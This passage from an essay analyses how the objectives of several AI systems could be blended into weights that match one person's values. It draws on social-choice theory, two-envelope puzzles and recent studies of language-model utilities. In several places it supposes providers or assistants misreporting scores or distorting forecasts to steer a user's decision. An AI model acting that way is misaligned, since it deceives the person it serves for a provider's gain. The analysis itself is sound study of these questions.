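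Providers could take advantage of this. AI 1's provider would gain if the company added the experimental treatment to the list. AI 2's provider could then restore the original range by pretending that AI 2 rates the experimental treatment no worse than the outdated one. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that no method of this kind is immune to lying if it respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one participant.

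If the company knew Alice's values, it wouldn't need any of these methods. Suppose the full medical benefit is worth $20,000 to her. She then chooses the intensive treatment whether or not the experimental one is on the list, because the extra benefit is worth $12,000 to her and costs $7,000. But if we rescale both systems' scores to run from 0 to 1, adding the experimental treatment reduces AI 1's share of her weights from 67% to 17%.

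## Uncertain weights and differing beliefs

Even if a blend matches Alice's values exactly, she and a company building an assistant for her may not know its weights. The AI systems may also disagree with each other, or with her, about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem covers neither problem, because it assumes known preferences and agreed probabilities.

### When only the weights are unknown

Let AI 1's objective again be length of life and AI 2's be comfort. Alice thinks her weights on them are equally likely to be 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.8. AI 1 scores chemotherapy at 0.80 and AI 2 scores it at 0.30, so chemotherapy is worth either 0.60 or 0.40 to her, and 0.50 on average. She gets the same number if she first averages the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50.

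On a fixed scale this always works, because a blend's score is linear in its weights. If E stands for the average over Alice's uncertainty, then for any option x

E[w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x)] = E[w₁]U₁(x) + E[w₂]U₂(x)

Someone unsure which of several blends to use can act on their average, which is also a blend because averaging non-negative weights never produces a negative one. Similarly, if every utility function that Alice considers possible lies within ε of some blend, their average also lies within ε of a blend.

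The calculation assumes that a point on Alice's scale matters equally whichever weights are right. We made the weights add up to one in both cases, but her preferences didn't require that.

### When the unit decides the answer

Now suppose one unit of AI 2's objective is equally likely to be worth 4 units or 1/4 of a unit of AI 1's. In AI 1's units, AI 2's objective has an average weight of (4 + 1/4)/2 = 2.125, against 1 for AI 1's. In AI 2's units, AI 1's objective is worth either 1/4 or 4, so its average weight is 2.125, against 1 for AI 2's.

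The assistants' scores for palliative care are 0.30 and 0.80, the reverse of their scores for chemotherapy. The choice of unit therefore decides which treatment comes out ahead:

| Unit | Treatment | If AI 2's unit is worth 4 of AI 1's | If it is worth 1/4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1's | Chemotherapy | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.44 |
| AI 1's | Palliative care | 3.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| AI 2's | Chemotherapy | 0.50 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
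| AI 2's | Palliative care | 0.88 | 2.00 | 1.44 |

Switching from AI 1's units to AI 2's multiplies the "1/4" column by four and divides the other by four. The better treatment within each column stays the same, but the "1/4" column now counts 16 times as much relative to the other. To get the same result in AI 1's units, Alice would have to change her odds from even to 16 to 1 in favor of "1/4". If the weights must instead add up to one, they are 0.2 and 0.8 or the reverse, and the two treatments tie at 0.55.

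On every scale, though, Alice ends up with a blend in which one unit of AI 2's objective is worth between 1/4 and 4 units of AI 1's. This follows from Harsanyi's theorem if we treat her two possible utility functions as the citizens. As long as she obeys the axioms and never opposes a ranking that both functions support, her choices follow a weighted sum of the two. Since each function is a blend, their weighted sum is also a blend, though her uncertainty leaves open which one she should use.

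### Envelopes and elephants

A well-known puzzle in decision theory has the same structure. One of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and a player picks one, which contains an amount m. The other contains either m/2 or 2m, with equal probability. That averages 1.25m, so it seems the player should switch. But the same reasoning would then favour switching back. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) describes one solution, using envelopes that contain $10 and $20. Switching either gains or loses $10, so on average it makes no difference. The mistake is to treat m as a fixed unit when it stands for $20 in one case and $10 in the other.

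Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) applies the puzzle to ethics. We can spare either one human or two elephants the same pain. We assume for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. We give even odds to the view that everyone's pain counts equally and the view that pain counts in proportion to neurons. Helping the elephants is then worth either twice or half as much as helping the human, which averages 1.25 times as much. But helping the human is worth either half or twice as much as helping the elephants, which also averages 1.25 times as much.

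The problem can arise within one person's preferences. Tomasik quotes an example by Alex Mennen in which someone prefers C to B and B to A. She thinks the gap in value between A and C is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between A and B. She has to choose between B and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A scores 0 and B scores 1, then C averages 6, so the lottery averages 1.2 and is better than B. If A scores 0 and C scores 1, then B averages 0.3 and is better than the lottery, which averages 0.2.

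Tomasik thinks that whether there is a right scale depends on what we are uncertain about. If someone has a single utility function and is unsure only of a fact, such as how active certain parts of an elephant's brain are, the scale is fixed and averaging is correct. Someone torn between two utility functions has no such scale, because each function's unit is arbitrary.

Alice's uncertainty could be of either sort. Suppose AI 2 measures comfort with a wearable sensor, and she knows exactly how much life she would give up to avoid a given pain, but not how much pain a point on the sensor represents. A month of life then has the same value to her in both cases, so AI 1's units are the right ones and palliative care is the better choice. But if she knows exactly how the patient would feel and is unsure how much that matters compared with living longer, neither unit is obviously the one to hold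 fixed.

Tomasik prefers to handle this sort of uncertainty with a "moral parliament", in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over how to divide resources. A hospital with a hundred such patients might give chemotherapy to some and palliative care to others. Bargaining needs no common unit, but it can lead to choices that no blend would favour, because no blend scores a mixture of two treatments higher than the better of the two alone.

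If we score the best outcome 1 and the worst 0 under each view, the human and the elephants tie. Tomasik doubts this rule works in general. Under it, someone unsure whether to value only her own welfare or that of all animals would probably have to be selfish, because it is much easier to move her own welfare a given fraction of the way from worst to best than to do the same for all animals.

Shiller defends a project that compares the welfare of different species and measures everything in human units. People know from experience how bad their own pain feels, whichever theory of elephants' brains is correct. On this view, most of the uncertainty in the project is factual, so averaging in human units is legitimate. An elephant could use the same argument to measure everything in elephant units and might decide to help the human. The answer therefore depends on whose experience supplies the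 unit, though the two conclusions don't contradict each other because the elephant would have different evidence. Shiller also thinks that different ethical theories can share a scale if they are similar enough.

Alice can look for a fixed unit in her own preferences. Suppose she can choose between promising a patient an extra month of life if AI 2's unit turns out to be worth 4 and promising the same if it turns out to be worth 1/4. If she is indifferent between the promises, a month of life matters equally in both cases and she should use AI 1's units. If she is instead indifferent when the promise is an hour of comfort, she should use AI 2's. If she prefers one promise, the amount of compensation she would need to accept the other gives an exchange rate between the two cases. If she has no answer, she is in the same position as someone whose values fix only a range of weights.

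### Why it pays to find out

Suppose Alice has settled on AI 1's units. Palliative care averages 2.00 and chemotherapy 1.44, so she should choose palliative care if she has to decide now. But she might learn how much comfort matters from a long conversation with the patient. She would then choose palliative care if AI 2's unit is worth 4 and chemotherapy if it is worth 1/4. This plan gives her 3.50 half the time and 0.88 the other half, which averages 2.19. She should therefore be willing to give up almost 0.19 units of AI 1's objective to have the conversation first.

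This plan scores too low under the average weights. They fix the value of AI 2's unit at 2.125 whatever Alice learns, so the plan scores the same as a coin toss between the two treatments. That score is 1.72, below the 2.00 for immediate palliative care, so an assistant using the average weights would advise her to skip the conversation. The plan is valuable because it leads to each treatment only when that treatment is the better one, and fixed weights can't account for that.

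In AI 2's units the ranking of the treatments reverses, but the conversation is still worth about 0.19 units. So Alice can decide that it is worth finding out more without settling on a scale, although how much she should pay may depend on the scale.

We could include the uncertainty in the description of the outcome, so that "palliative care when comfort matters a lot" and "palliative care when it matters little" are separate outcomes. Alice scores them 3.50 and 0.50. The AI systems' scores don't depend on what matters to Alice, so every blend gives both outcomes the same score and is off by at least 1.50 on one of them. All of Alice's scores lie between 0.50 and 3.50, so no blend has a smaller maximum error than giving every outcome a score of 2.00. Once she has had the conversation, a blend can match her scores exactly again, but its weights will depend on what she learned.

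### Planning for the worst weights

Alice might cautiously judge each treatment by the lowest score it gets under any weights she considers possible. She would then rank every pair of options, unlike the undecided people that Kurata and Nakamura study.

With the earlier range of weights, from 0.4 to 0.6 on AI 1 and the rest on AI 2, the lowest scores are 0.53 for chemotherapy with the new anti-nausea drug, 0.50 for palliative care and 0.54 for reduced-dose chemotherapy. She chooses the reduced dose, the only one of the three that her range of weights had ruled out.

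Her caution also violates independence. She prefers a coin toss between the other two treatments to either one alone, because each treatment scores well at the weights where the other scores badly, and the toss therefore scores at least 0.56 across the whole range. As with the coin toss for the kidney, no blend can represent that preference, even though she never opposes a ranking that both AI systems share.

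Nor does caution avoid the problem of scale. These are the lowest scores for the same range of values in three different units:

| | Weights add up to one | AI 1's units | AI 2's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy with the new drug | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Reduced-dose chemotherapy | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Palliative care | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Each unit favours a different treatment. A company that advertised its assistant as cautious would still have to choose a unit, and could pick the one that favours the treatment it sells.

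### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far everyone has agreed about the probabilities. When they don't, the unanimity condition can give the wrong result.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two men who have agreed to fight a duel. Each scores winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting. Both men prefer the duel, but only because their beliefs contradict each other. A man prefers fighting only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6, and two men who agreed about the odds couldn't both do that.

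Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015, dating from 1997). He argues that when people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it, their agreement gives society no reason to make that choice.

AI providers could agree in the same way. Two companies supply Alice's hospital, which is considering a contest that would make the winner its only supplier. Each company's assistant has an objective that follows the company's interests, and each estimates that its own company has an 85% chance of winning. Alice wants to keep both suppliers.

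| | AI 1 | AI 2 | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both suppliers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contest, AI 1's company wins | 1 | −5 | −0.4 |
| Contest, AI 2's company wins | −5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Contest, by each assistant's own estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

Both assistants recommend the contest and Alice opposes it, yet the blend 0.1U₁ + 0.1U₂ matches her values exactly. If we took this disagreement as a violation of the unanimity condition, we would wrongly conclude that no blend matches her values.

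The providers' estimates are also misleading when combined. Multiplying each assistant's expected utility by its weight and adding the results gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, which looks like a small gain for Alice, although she loses 0.4 whoever wins. Collina and colleagues draw conclusions about Alice from this kind of weighted sum, a method that works only if everyone uses the same probabilities.

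An auditor who collects the assistants' recommendations therefore can't tell whether a shared recommendation reflects their objectives or their forecasts. The auditor can solve this by giving them the probabilities to use when ranking options. If both assistants assumed that each company has an even chance, both would score the contest at −2 and reject it, as Alice does.

Mongin's criticism also applies when people agree about the probabilities, because they can still have different reasons for the same preference. In the earlier example with four drugs, AI 1 and AI 2 both ranked a trial above drug 3, each because the trial included its own sponsor's drug. A society could reasonably ignore such an agreement, but it is still as good as any other as evidence about blends. Both AIs used the same probabilities, so every blend must rank the trial above drug 3, whatever their reasons.

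### Why no compromise can respect every agreement

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result in 1979 on combining the parties' beliefs while satisfying the unanimity condition, and Mongin proved another in 1995. According to Baccelli and Pivato's (2020) summary of Mongin's theorem in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, respecting every unanimous preference is essentially incompatible with differing beliefs unless society follows one of its members.

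A bet shows why. AI 1 thinks that some event has probability p₁, and AI 2 thinks that it has a lower probability p₂. Choose a number q between the two. Now arrange a deal with these effects, measured by how much each change in an AI system's objective moves Alice's score:

- If the event happens, AI 1 gains 1 − q and AI 2 loses 1 − q.
- If it doesn't happen, AI 1 loses q and AI 2 gains q.

AI 1 expects to gain p₁ − q and AI 2 expects to gain q − p₂. Both are positive, so both systems accept the deal. Alice's score is the sum of the two effects, which is zero either way. If we subtract a small enough amount from each system's payoff, both still accept, but Alice now loses for certain, whatever she believes.

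As long as the outcomes allow deals like this, Alice will oppose some of the systems' unanimous rankings if she gives positive weight to two systems that disagree about any probability. To always respect unanimity, she would have to follow one of the two and ignore the other. This conclusion is disturbing for a society, but for Alice it only means that disagreeing with the systems' unanimous rankings in this way isn't evidence against a blend.

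### Counting agreement only where probabilities are shared

Gilboa and colleagues think that the impossibility results rest on an unreasonable premise. They argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't claim that it should be stopped. Their own condition requires society to be indifferent between two options when everyone in it is, but only if everyone also agrees on the probabilities of the options' possible outcomes.

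They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and society's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The weights on the probabilities must add up to one, but some weights in either sum could be negative unless we add further conditions.

The condition on preferences also settles how to combine beliefs, and the first step of the proof shows why. It considers an event that every member thinks is exactly 50% likely, and two prizes that society doesn't value equally. One bet pays the better prize if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and the other bet does the reverse. Each member is indifferent between the bets, so society must be too, which is possible only if society also considers the event 50% likely. The rest of the proof extends this result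 to events whose likelihood the members disagree about.

This makes the condition too strict for Alice. Suppose both assistants put the chance that a patient has an infection at 50%, but Alice has examined him and puts it at 70%. She would prefer a bet that gives the better prize if he is infected to one that gives it if he is not, while both assistants would be indifferent. She therefore fails the condition even if her values are a perfect blend of the assistants' objectives. To test her values alone, we need options whose probabilities she and the assistants agree on, such as a coin toss or a trial that assigns treatments at random. Harsanyi's original theorem applies unchanged to those options, and its weights describe only what Alice wants.

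Separating values from beliefs also affects how Alice should use the assistants' advice. Howard Raiffa noticed in the 1960s that a panel of experts can unanimously prefer one option even though another scores higher when we average their utilities and their probabilities separately. According to Gilboa and colleagues, he thought averaging them separately was the correct method. Alice can go further by using her own values and asking the assistants only for probabilities. She would still need to watch for assistants that distort their forecasts to get the decision they want.

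### Weights that follow successful predictions

Other researchers accept bets between the parties and study how a machine that serves both should behave. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as companies or countries, that might build one AI system together instead of competing with separate ones. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party's outcome is judged by its own estimate.

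Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example with two people, here called Bob and Carol, and a robot that divides a cake between them. Each person scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Bob is 90% sure it will be red and Carol is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Bob when it is red and to Carol when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

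No robot with fixed weights can provide it. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Carol all of it if Bob's weight is below 1/3, cuts it in half if his weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Bob all of it if his weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these choices tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, one person expects no more than 20.

The robot has to change the weights when it sees the cake. Its new weight on each person is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the person had given to what the robot observed. Suppose Bob and Carol start with equal weights and the cake is red:

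| | Weight before | Probability given to red | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Carol | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Giving Bob the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Carol scores 3. If Bob and Carol had disagreed less strongly, each only 60% sure of their prediction, the new weights would have been 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Bob everything would then have scored 18, so the robot would have cut the cake in half.

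The arithmetic is the same as for updating a belief on new evidence, and it follows from the geometry behind Harsanyi's theorem. An efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights, where E₁ uses Bob's probabilities and E₂ uses Carol's. The robot can choose separately for each colour, and the part of this sum that depends on what it does with a red cake is

w₁P₁(red)E₁[U₁ | red] + w₂P₂(red)E₂[U₂ | red]

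After seeing red, the robot therefore acts as if the weights were w₁P₁(red) and w₂P₂(red). If Bob and Carol agree about the probabilities, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. In this special case, Critch and Russell's result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a simulated grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. When every move succeeded, the agent headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of the weights had shifted towards the first party by a factor of about six. In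 a run where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the party that had been certain of success immediately lost all its influence.

The losing party may regret the arrangement and be tempted to withdraw. Desai and colleagues estimated what each party would expect at every step by its own beliefs, and the second party's expectations fell sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2. Critch notes that efficiency alone doesn't make a deal acceptable, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient. Critch adds that the parties may misreport their beliefs, and that the result assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

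Gilboa and colleagues would call Bob and Carol's agreement spurious, since at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. But Bob and Carol can reasonably want a robot that honours their bet, because the robot belongs to them, whereas Alice has made no such bet. If AI 1 forecasts the spread of an infection better than AI 2 does, she has a reason to trust its forecasts more, but not to care more about its objective.

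Critch points out that a person following the shifting rule might feel that she was discovering moral truths by observing the world. That could make sense if Alice thought good forecasts were a sign of good values. Her weights would then have been uncertain from the start, and the forecasts would be evidence about them. Otherwise, her weights should not change.

A jointly owned assistant could therefore match Alice's values at launch and diverge from them later. Suppose the companies behind AI 1 and AI 2 build one together, with equal weights on length of life and comfort, and AI 1's company then wins a bet like Bob's. If the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, the assistant scores intensive chemotherapy at 0.82 and ordinary chemotherapy at 0.75. Alice ranks ordinary chemotherapy higher for every weight she considers acceptable.

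She could ask for an assistant that keeps its weights fixed and uses good predictions only to decide whose forecasts to rely on. The companies might refuse to build it because, as with the cake, fixed weights can leave at least one of them expecting less than it would get from the bet.

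## How well blends fit measured human judgments

The examples so far gave a table of scores for every AI system. Real systems have no such table, so to test whether a blend fits Alice, we have to estimate the scores from what the systems say and choose. These estimates mean little unless a system's choices are consistent enough to come from one utility function.

### Whether language models have utility functions

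Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models do have utility functions. They drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked in both orders and counted how often each outcome won. Then they fitted a formula that gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ²:

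probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root gives 84%.

The formula predicted held-out choices better for larger models. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle (x beats y, y beats z, z beats x) fell below 1% in the largest.

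These utilities are estimated from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so they may not be the kind that Harsanyi's theorem requires. A model that always picks $1,000 over $10, and $10 over nothing, could have almost any attitude to a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing. But Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, which matters more for blends than the low rate of preference cycles.

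Newer models look just as orderly on questions of this type. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of their held-out choices on average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom about how extra options affect a choice, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.

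### When the question changes

A utility function that fits one list of questions may not fit another. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by checking whether models became less likely to choose an option as it improved. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed the test for an alternative if it never chose the option less often as the option improved.

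GPT-5.4 passed the test 41.3% of the time without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not always increase with size. The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure, but the scores are still much lower than the low rate of cycles would suggest.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that someone with a fixed ranking can still make errors, so inconsistent answers don't by themselves rule out a utility function. But those errors should follow a pattern. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices.

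Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found larger departures from this pattern than any single noisy ranking would produce. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The seven models they tested still departed from the pattern when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

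A mixture of up to five rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice, often predicted a model's held-out choices better than a single ranking did. This doesn't always mean that the model has several sets of values, because mixtures also appeared on factual questions. When ranking 50 American cities by population, one model put Denver forty-first in its main ranking and third in some of the others. For Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough on three of the four tasks.

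A model that switches between rankings uses one objective at a time, and Alice can't tell which one it will use. It is therefore not a blend, which weighs several objectives in every decision.

Rewording a question affects models' answers less than changing how its options are presented. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), paraphrasing left most answers unchanged, but reordering the options substantially changed all six models' choices. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also reports larger effects from the labels and order of the options than from the framing of the question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, swapping the two patients' positions sometimes changed which one a model favoured, but did not clearly change which traits it prioritised. Mazeika and colleagues asked in both orders and averaged the results,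 which removes the order effect from the estimate, but Alice sees her options in only one order.

The task around a question affects models' choices more than the question's wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. In one model's comparisons of countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing.

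The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed when utilities were fitted separately in each of five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. The exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

The right weights depend on how much each AI values one good relative to another. Suppose Alice values length of life and comfort equally, and AI 1 does too when it answers a question asked without context. A weight of one on AI 1 then matches her values. If AI 1 values comfort 2.47 times as much as length of life when it helps her write a letter to a patient, the same blend overvalues comfort by that factor. To correct this, she would have to cut AI 1's weight to about 0.4 and put 0.6 on a system that scores only length of life. Language models' values seem stable enough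 to rank very good and very bad outcomes, but not for Alice to use one set of weights for every task.

It is also unclear how far these utilities guide what models do. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that also found gaps between the values models state and the choices they make.

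A blend needs to represent what a system's behaviour promotes, which its stated preferences may not reflect. This problem is less serious if the objectives belong to the companies, since a drug maker can have a steady interest in selling its drug even if its assistant states different preferences from task to task. But the experiments on blends have measured the models' answers, not the companies' interests.

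### Moral scores and film ratings

In their first paper, Collina and colleagues created a market of AI systems by varying a prompt. They took 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and asked GPT-4.1 mini to score each action from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right). The prompt that stood in for Alice described an everyday person who relies on gut feeling. Another model then rewrote this prompt 100 times, and each version served as a separate AI system, or persona.

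A second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Here Alice's score for a film was its average rating from human viewers, and the personas were 100 versions of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer would. In both tests the researchers compared four ways of matching Alice:

- the best single persona
- the plain average of the personas
- a weighted sum with any non-negative weights
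- a weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to one

They divided the scenarios or films into five parts, fitted the weights on four parts and measured the error on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test. This is called cross-validation, and it prevents a method from scoring well by memorising the data. They also varied the number of personas from 1 to 100, adding them in 100 different random orders. The error of the weighted sums kept falling as they added personas, though by less each time. With all 100, the results were roughly these:

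| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in mean squared error, any non-negative weights | 52% | 75% |
| Fall in mean squared error, weights adding up to one | 52% | 71% |
| Personas with a weight above zero, any non-negative weights | 18 | 26 |

The falls in mean squared error are relative to the best single persona. Because this measure squares each miss, the falls are smaller in root mean squared error (RMSE), which uses the units of the original scores. A 52% fall in mean squared error is a 31% fall in RMSE, and a 75% fall is a 50% fall in RMSE.

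The ETHICS result is not evidence about people, because the same model played Alice and all 100 personas. The test shows that several rewordings of a prompt can together imitate the original. Collina and colleagues also tried personas based on six different outlooks, including those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate. The weighted sums again did best, but Alice was still GPT-4.1 mini with the same prompt.

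The personas in the market differed only because rewording a prompt changes a model's scores, a sensitivity that researchers who measure models' values treat as a nuisance. Companies with competing interests might differ much more, or in ways that no rewording would produce.

The film test is better because real people supplied the ratings. But an average rating may not represent anyone's taste. Suppose one viewer gives two films 5 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 5. Both films average 3, so a blend that scores each film 3 matches the averages exactly but is 2 points off every individual rating.

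Plain averaging did badly in both tests, which suggests that the personas were biased in the same direction. This is evidence against the hope that developers' mistakes will cancel out when they all try to match Alice's values.

However, some of the shared lean may be harmless. The published formula for these fits has no constant term, although the definition of a blend allows one. If every persona rated films half a point higher than people do, the difference would count as error in the fit, even though adding a constant to every score doesn't change any preferences. It would also count as error for the best single persona, so part of the weighted sums' advantage may come from correcting the general level of the scores.

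The 18 and 26 personas also do not correspond to 18 and 26 distinct values. When many personas are nearly alike, small differences in the data alone can lead a fit to give weight to one and none to another.

### Survey answers from people and groups

Collina and colleagues came closer to Alice's situation with OpinionQA, a dataset published in 2023. It contains answers to American opinion surveys from individual people and nine language models. The researchers scored the answer a person chose as 1 and the others as 0. For a model, each answer's score was the probability that the model would give that answer. They fitted weights separately for 50 randomly chosen people from each survey.

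On average, the best non-negative combination of models beat the best single model in all four surveys with reported results, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew. This is the paper's only test in which the target was an individual person.

Its scoring is crude, though. If Alice says that a problem matters "a great deal", then "a fair amount" and "not at all" count as equally bad answers for her. A blend would have to match people's preferences among the answers they didn't choose, and the survey didn't measure those.

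Free weights can also lower the error without improving the match. Suppose a model always gives one answer a score of 1 and the others 0, and picks Alice's answer half the time. Its squared error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1. Halving its scores changes these errors to 0.25 and 1.25, which lowers the average to 0.75 but leaves the model's preferences the same. Such scaling can't explain much of the gain on ETHICS and MovieLens, where weights that had to add up to one did nearly as well. In the surveys, it could account for some of the free weights' lead over the best single model.

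In their follow-up paper, Collina and colleagues replaced the individuals with demographic groups and added a constant to the fit. A group's score for an answer was the share of its members who chose that answer. They used a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. They divided the public in nine ways, including by political ideology, religion, income and age.

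Weighted combinations again did better than the best single model or the plain average, and the fit improved with more models. Choosing the weights helped most when the researchers divided the public by traits such as religion or political party. For race and sex in the 2021 survey, the plain average did almost as well as the best weighted combination once there were enough models.

Some groups were consistently harder to fit than others:

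| Division | Hardest group to fit |
|---|---|
| Political ideology, both surveys | Very conservative |
| Religion, 2017 | Protestant |
| Religion, 2021 | Agnostic |
| Income, 2021 | $100,000 or more |

The hardest groups to fit had an RMSE 5% to 20% above the average for their division. The gap is modest, but it is based on group averages, and individual members may be much further from any blend. Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on particular models, so they would lose more if one of those models left the market.

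Chawla and colleagues found a related pattern in people's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas. About 59% of the human choices fitted a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% fitted one that protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembled the first. Giving that model weight would do little to represent the values of someone who held the second view, even though a model that closely matches the majority can look well aligned on average.

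The nine models in OpinionQA are several generations old, and someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether today's models do better. The answer is hard to guess because there are now more companies to choose from, but Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities.

Even with new models, the test would be inadequate. These experiments all report average errors, which can hide a much larger worst-case error, and none of them had people or models choose between gambles. A blend could reproduce every rating and survey answer and still disagree with Alice about a risky treatment, as AI 1 did when it ranked the three drugs correctly but preferred the trial.

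Using a model to fill in Alice's missing answers would be risky. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested models that turn a person's description of her preferences into dollar values for items and into choices between priced offers. The values and the choices did not fit a single utility function.

### Learning the objectives from people's choices

Engineers who personalise chatbots use much the same formula, but they create the objectives themselves by learning a few base reward functions from many people's choices. They then describe each person by her weights on those functions. This should be an easier test than Alice's, because the base functions are trained to fit people, while Alice has to use the objectives of existing AI systems.

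*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains why each user needs personal weights. If one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a single reward function gives both styles about the same score and satisfies neither user.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each person's reward is a convex combination of the bases. For a new user, it keeps the bases fixed and learns only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also uses a weighted sum but allows negative weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also separates what all users share from a small set of numbers for each person.

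These methods usually assume that people choose with some randomness. If a person's rewards for two answers are r₁ and r₂, LoRe takes the probability that she prefers the first to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The bases and weights are the ones that make people's recorded choices most probable.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much the personal weights add. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, and allowed both to be negative. On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each, and tried 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 bases. With five or more bases, the methods predicted the following shares of people's choices:

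| | Choices used in training | Held-out choices |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no personal weights | – | 64% |
| LoRe | 99.5% | 61% |
| Method of Eldagla and colleagues | 72.5% | 67% |

LoRe almost memorised its training data and predicted new choices less accurately than the reward model it started from. Its published accuracies were higher, but Eldagla and colleagues corresponded with its authors and report that a bug in the released code affected those figures.

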